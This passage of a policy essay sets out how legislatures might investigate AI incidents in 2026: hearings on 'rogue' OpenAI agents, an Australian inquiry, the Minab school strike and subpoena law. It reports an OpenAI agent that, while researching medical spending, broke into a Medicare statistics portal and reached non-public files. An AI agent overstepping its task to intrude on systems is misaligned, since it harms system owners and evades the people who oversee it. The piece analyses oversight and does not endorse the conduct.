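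Hawley had also settled on a remedy. The day before, he had outlined a bill in the Washington Post to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The idea may well be right, but a chair who announces his answer before the inquiry makes it easier for others to treat the inquiry as a campaign. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

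Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing on AI risks. Hawley's and Blumenthal's subcommittees both belong to that committee, so she could ask them to combine their work and write one report. They should name who must act on each recommendation, and OpenAI and the relevant agencies should reply in writing within a few months. The committee should then call them back to explain any recommendations they have not carried out.

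### Private interviews and whistleblowers

Executives often lack first-hand knowledge of an incident. At the New York hearing, when members asked OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, about researchers the company had fired, she said she had not been involved and did not know whether they lost their jobs for sharing information (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Staff should first interview the engineers who ran the tests, the people who watched the alerts and whoever could have stopped the work. Witnesses can also admit mistakes more easily in a private interview than on television.

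The public still needs to hear from senior people. Representative Gregory Meeks argued that private questioning of Nvidia's chief executive was critical but should not replace a public hearing. Members can use the transcripts of private interviews to decide which answers to challenge at a later public hearing.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may make other employees hesitate to speak to an evaluator or to Congress, whether or not the firings were justified. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns.

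Federal employees have had a legal right to give information to Congress since 1912. Employees of private companies rely on a patchwork of laws. For instance, one federal law protects staff of listed companies who report fraud to Congress, but it may not protect those who report an unsafe test, since that is not necessarily fraud.

A committee can reduce the risk to willing witnesses by subpoenaing them, so that they are obeying a legal order rather than volunteering. It should also keep their names from the company and request the relevant records broadly enough that the request does not point to one employee. It should check what witnesses say, because a sincere whistleblower may know only part of the story. If the information is classified, the witness needs to take it to an inspector general or a cleared committee, since giving it to an ordinary congressional office could be a crime.

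### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's parliament had an advantage over Congress because its own government was the victim and held some of the records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

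OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

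The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in late September. He announced a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents, and a forensic investigation with help from the country's signals intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

On 6 October a joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman again declined to appear, but the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI had wanted more facts before it told anyone, but had since learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which should worry any government that relies on its own monitoring.

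Australians got more from Kwon's evidence than Americans did from the US Senate hearing, because he could speak for OpenAI. His evidence also produced a commitment that members can check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to immediately notify those affected and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

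The Australian inquiry also did things in the wrong order. The committee questioned Kwon nearly seven weeks before almost 100 pages of government emails and messages were released on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They showed delays by both the government and OpenAI. The committee could now recall Kwon and question the officials who missed the email. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but this will not help much if reports go to an inbox that staff check once a day.

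### The Minab school strike

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is harder to investigate because the evidence is classified and people dispute what part AI played. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

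Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Since suppliers cannot see into classified networks, Congress has to get the evidence from the Pentagon.

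The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, so Congress had no public findings to question officials about. Members can learn more from a classified briefing, but they cannot repeat it to voters, and officials may choose what to include.

The armed services committees should ask for the records on this one target to find out the date of the intelligence, what Maven displayed, who approved the strike, how long that person had to check it, and what happened to any warning. These facts would help to distinguish three explanations. If the intelligence was out of date, people working without AI might have made the same mistake. If Maven gave old information too much weight, the software or its settings need to change. If officers had only moments to check each target, the main problem may have been the pace of the strikes.

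Truman's rule is useful here, but only up to a point. A committee can ask how officers checked a target without deciding which targets to bomb. But if the pace of the strikes caused the error, the cause was partly a commander's decision, and a committee that refused to discuss that decision would miss it. Members should examine whether the checks could keep up with the strikes, and leave the choice of military objectives to commanders.

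The committee should also ask for a version of the findings that it can publish. That version could probably include the age of the intelligence and the number of people who checked the target, though sources and methods may have to stay secret.

### What a committee cannot demand

The need for a legislative purpose also limits what a committee may ask. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that Congress has no power to expose people for the sake of exposure. The Court overturned a witness's conviction because a committee had not made clear how its questions related to its subject. A committee investigating OpenAI should therefore say at the start which laws it might change, such as those on incident reporting or liability, and connect its questions to them.

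Opponents of an investigation can use this limit against it. In November a federal prosecutor in Texas, Aaron Reitz, accused Senator Blumenthal of threatening the donors to President Trump's White House ballroom, who include Nvidia. Reitz told Blumenthal to preserve his records and warned of penalties. Blumenthal replied that he was looking into whether donors had received favours, which Congress may need to legislate against. The Constitution strongly protects members' legislative work, but it gives their witnesses less protection, and a letter like Reitz's may frighten those witnesses.

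Trade secrets require careful handling, but they do not generally excuse a company from complying with a subpoena. Staff can read sensitive records at the company's office, or agree not to publish details that would help a competitor. The company should have to justify each redaction.

It is less settled whether a company can withhold its lawyers' advice from a congressional committee. Committees have long claimed that they can override attorney-client privilege, but the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that the privilege still applies in congressional investigations. A company may have its lawyers investigate an incident and then claim that their report is privileged. The underlying logs and messages usually are not privileged, so a committee should request those as well. Executive privilege raises a similar problem for advice to the president, and disputes over it usually end in negotiation.

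Committees need cleared staff and secure rooms to review classified records. The executive also makes most classification decisions, so it can withhold embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. Committees should ask for a written reason each time it refuses to share information.

Even a valid subpoena can take months to enforce. If a witness defies one, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department may decline. The Senate can also ask a court to order a private company to comply. A new chair who expects resistance should therefore start the subpoena process in January rather than send several more letters first.

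### When a hearing gets in the way

The Hugging Face intrusion may have involved crimes, and several authorities are looking into it. Hugging Face reported it to the FBI. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. An advocacy group has also sued OpenAI. If a hearing is public, witnesses can learn what others have said in time to adjust their own accounts.

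The greatest danger is that granting a witness immunity will ruin a later prosecution. People may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, though companies have no such right. A committee can overcome a refusal by voting to seek a court order granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the testimony. Congress did this in 1987 for Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. A committee should speak to prosecutors before it interviews anyone who might face charges, and should rarely offer immunity.

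Hearings can also make a system less safe. Members should discuss a security flaw in closed session until the company has fixed it. They should also avoid treating every engineer who reports a problem as a suspect, or companies will write less down. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. If Congress creates a body to investigate AI incidents, it should give the body's reports the same protection.
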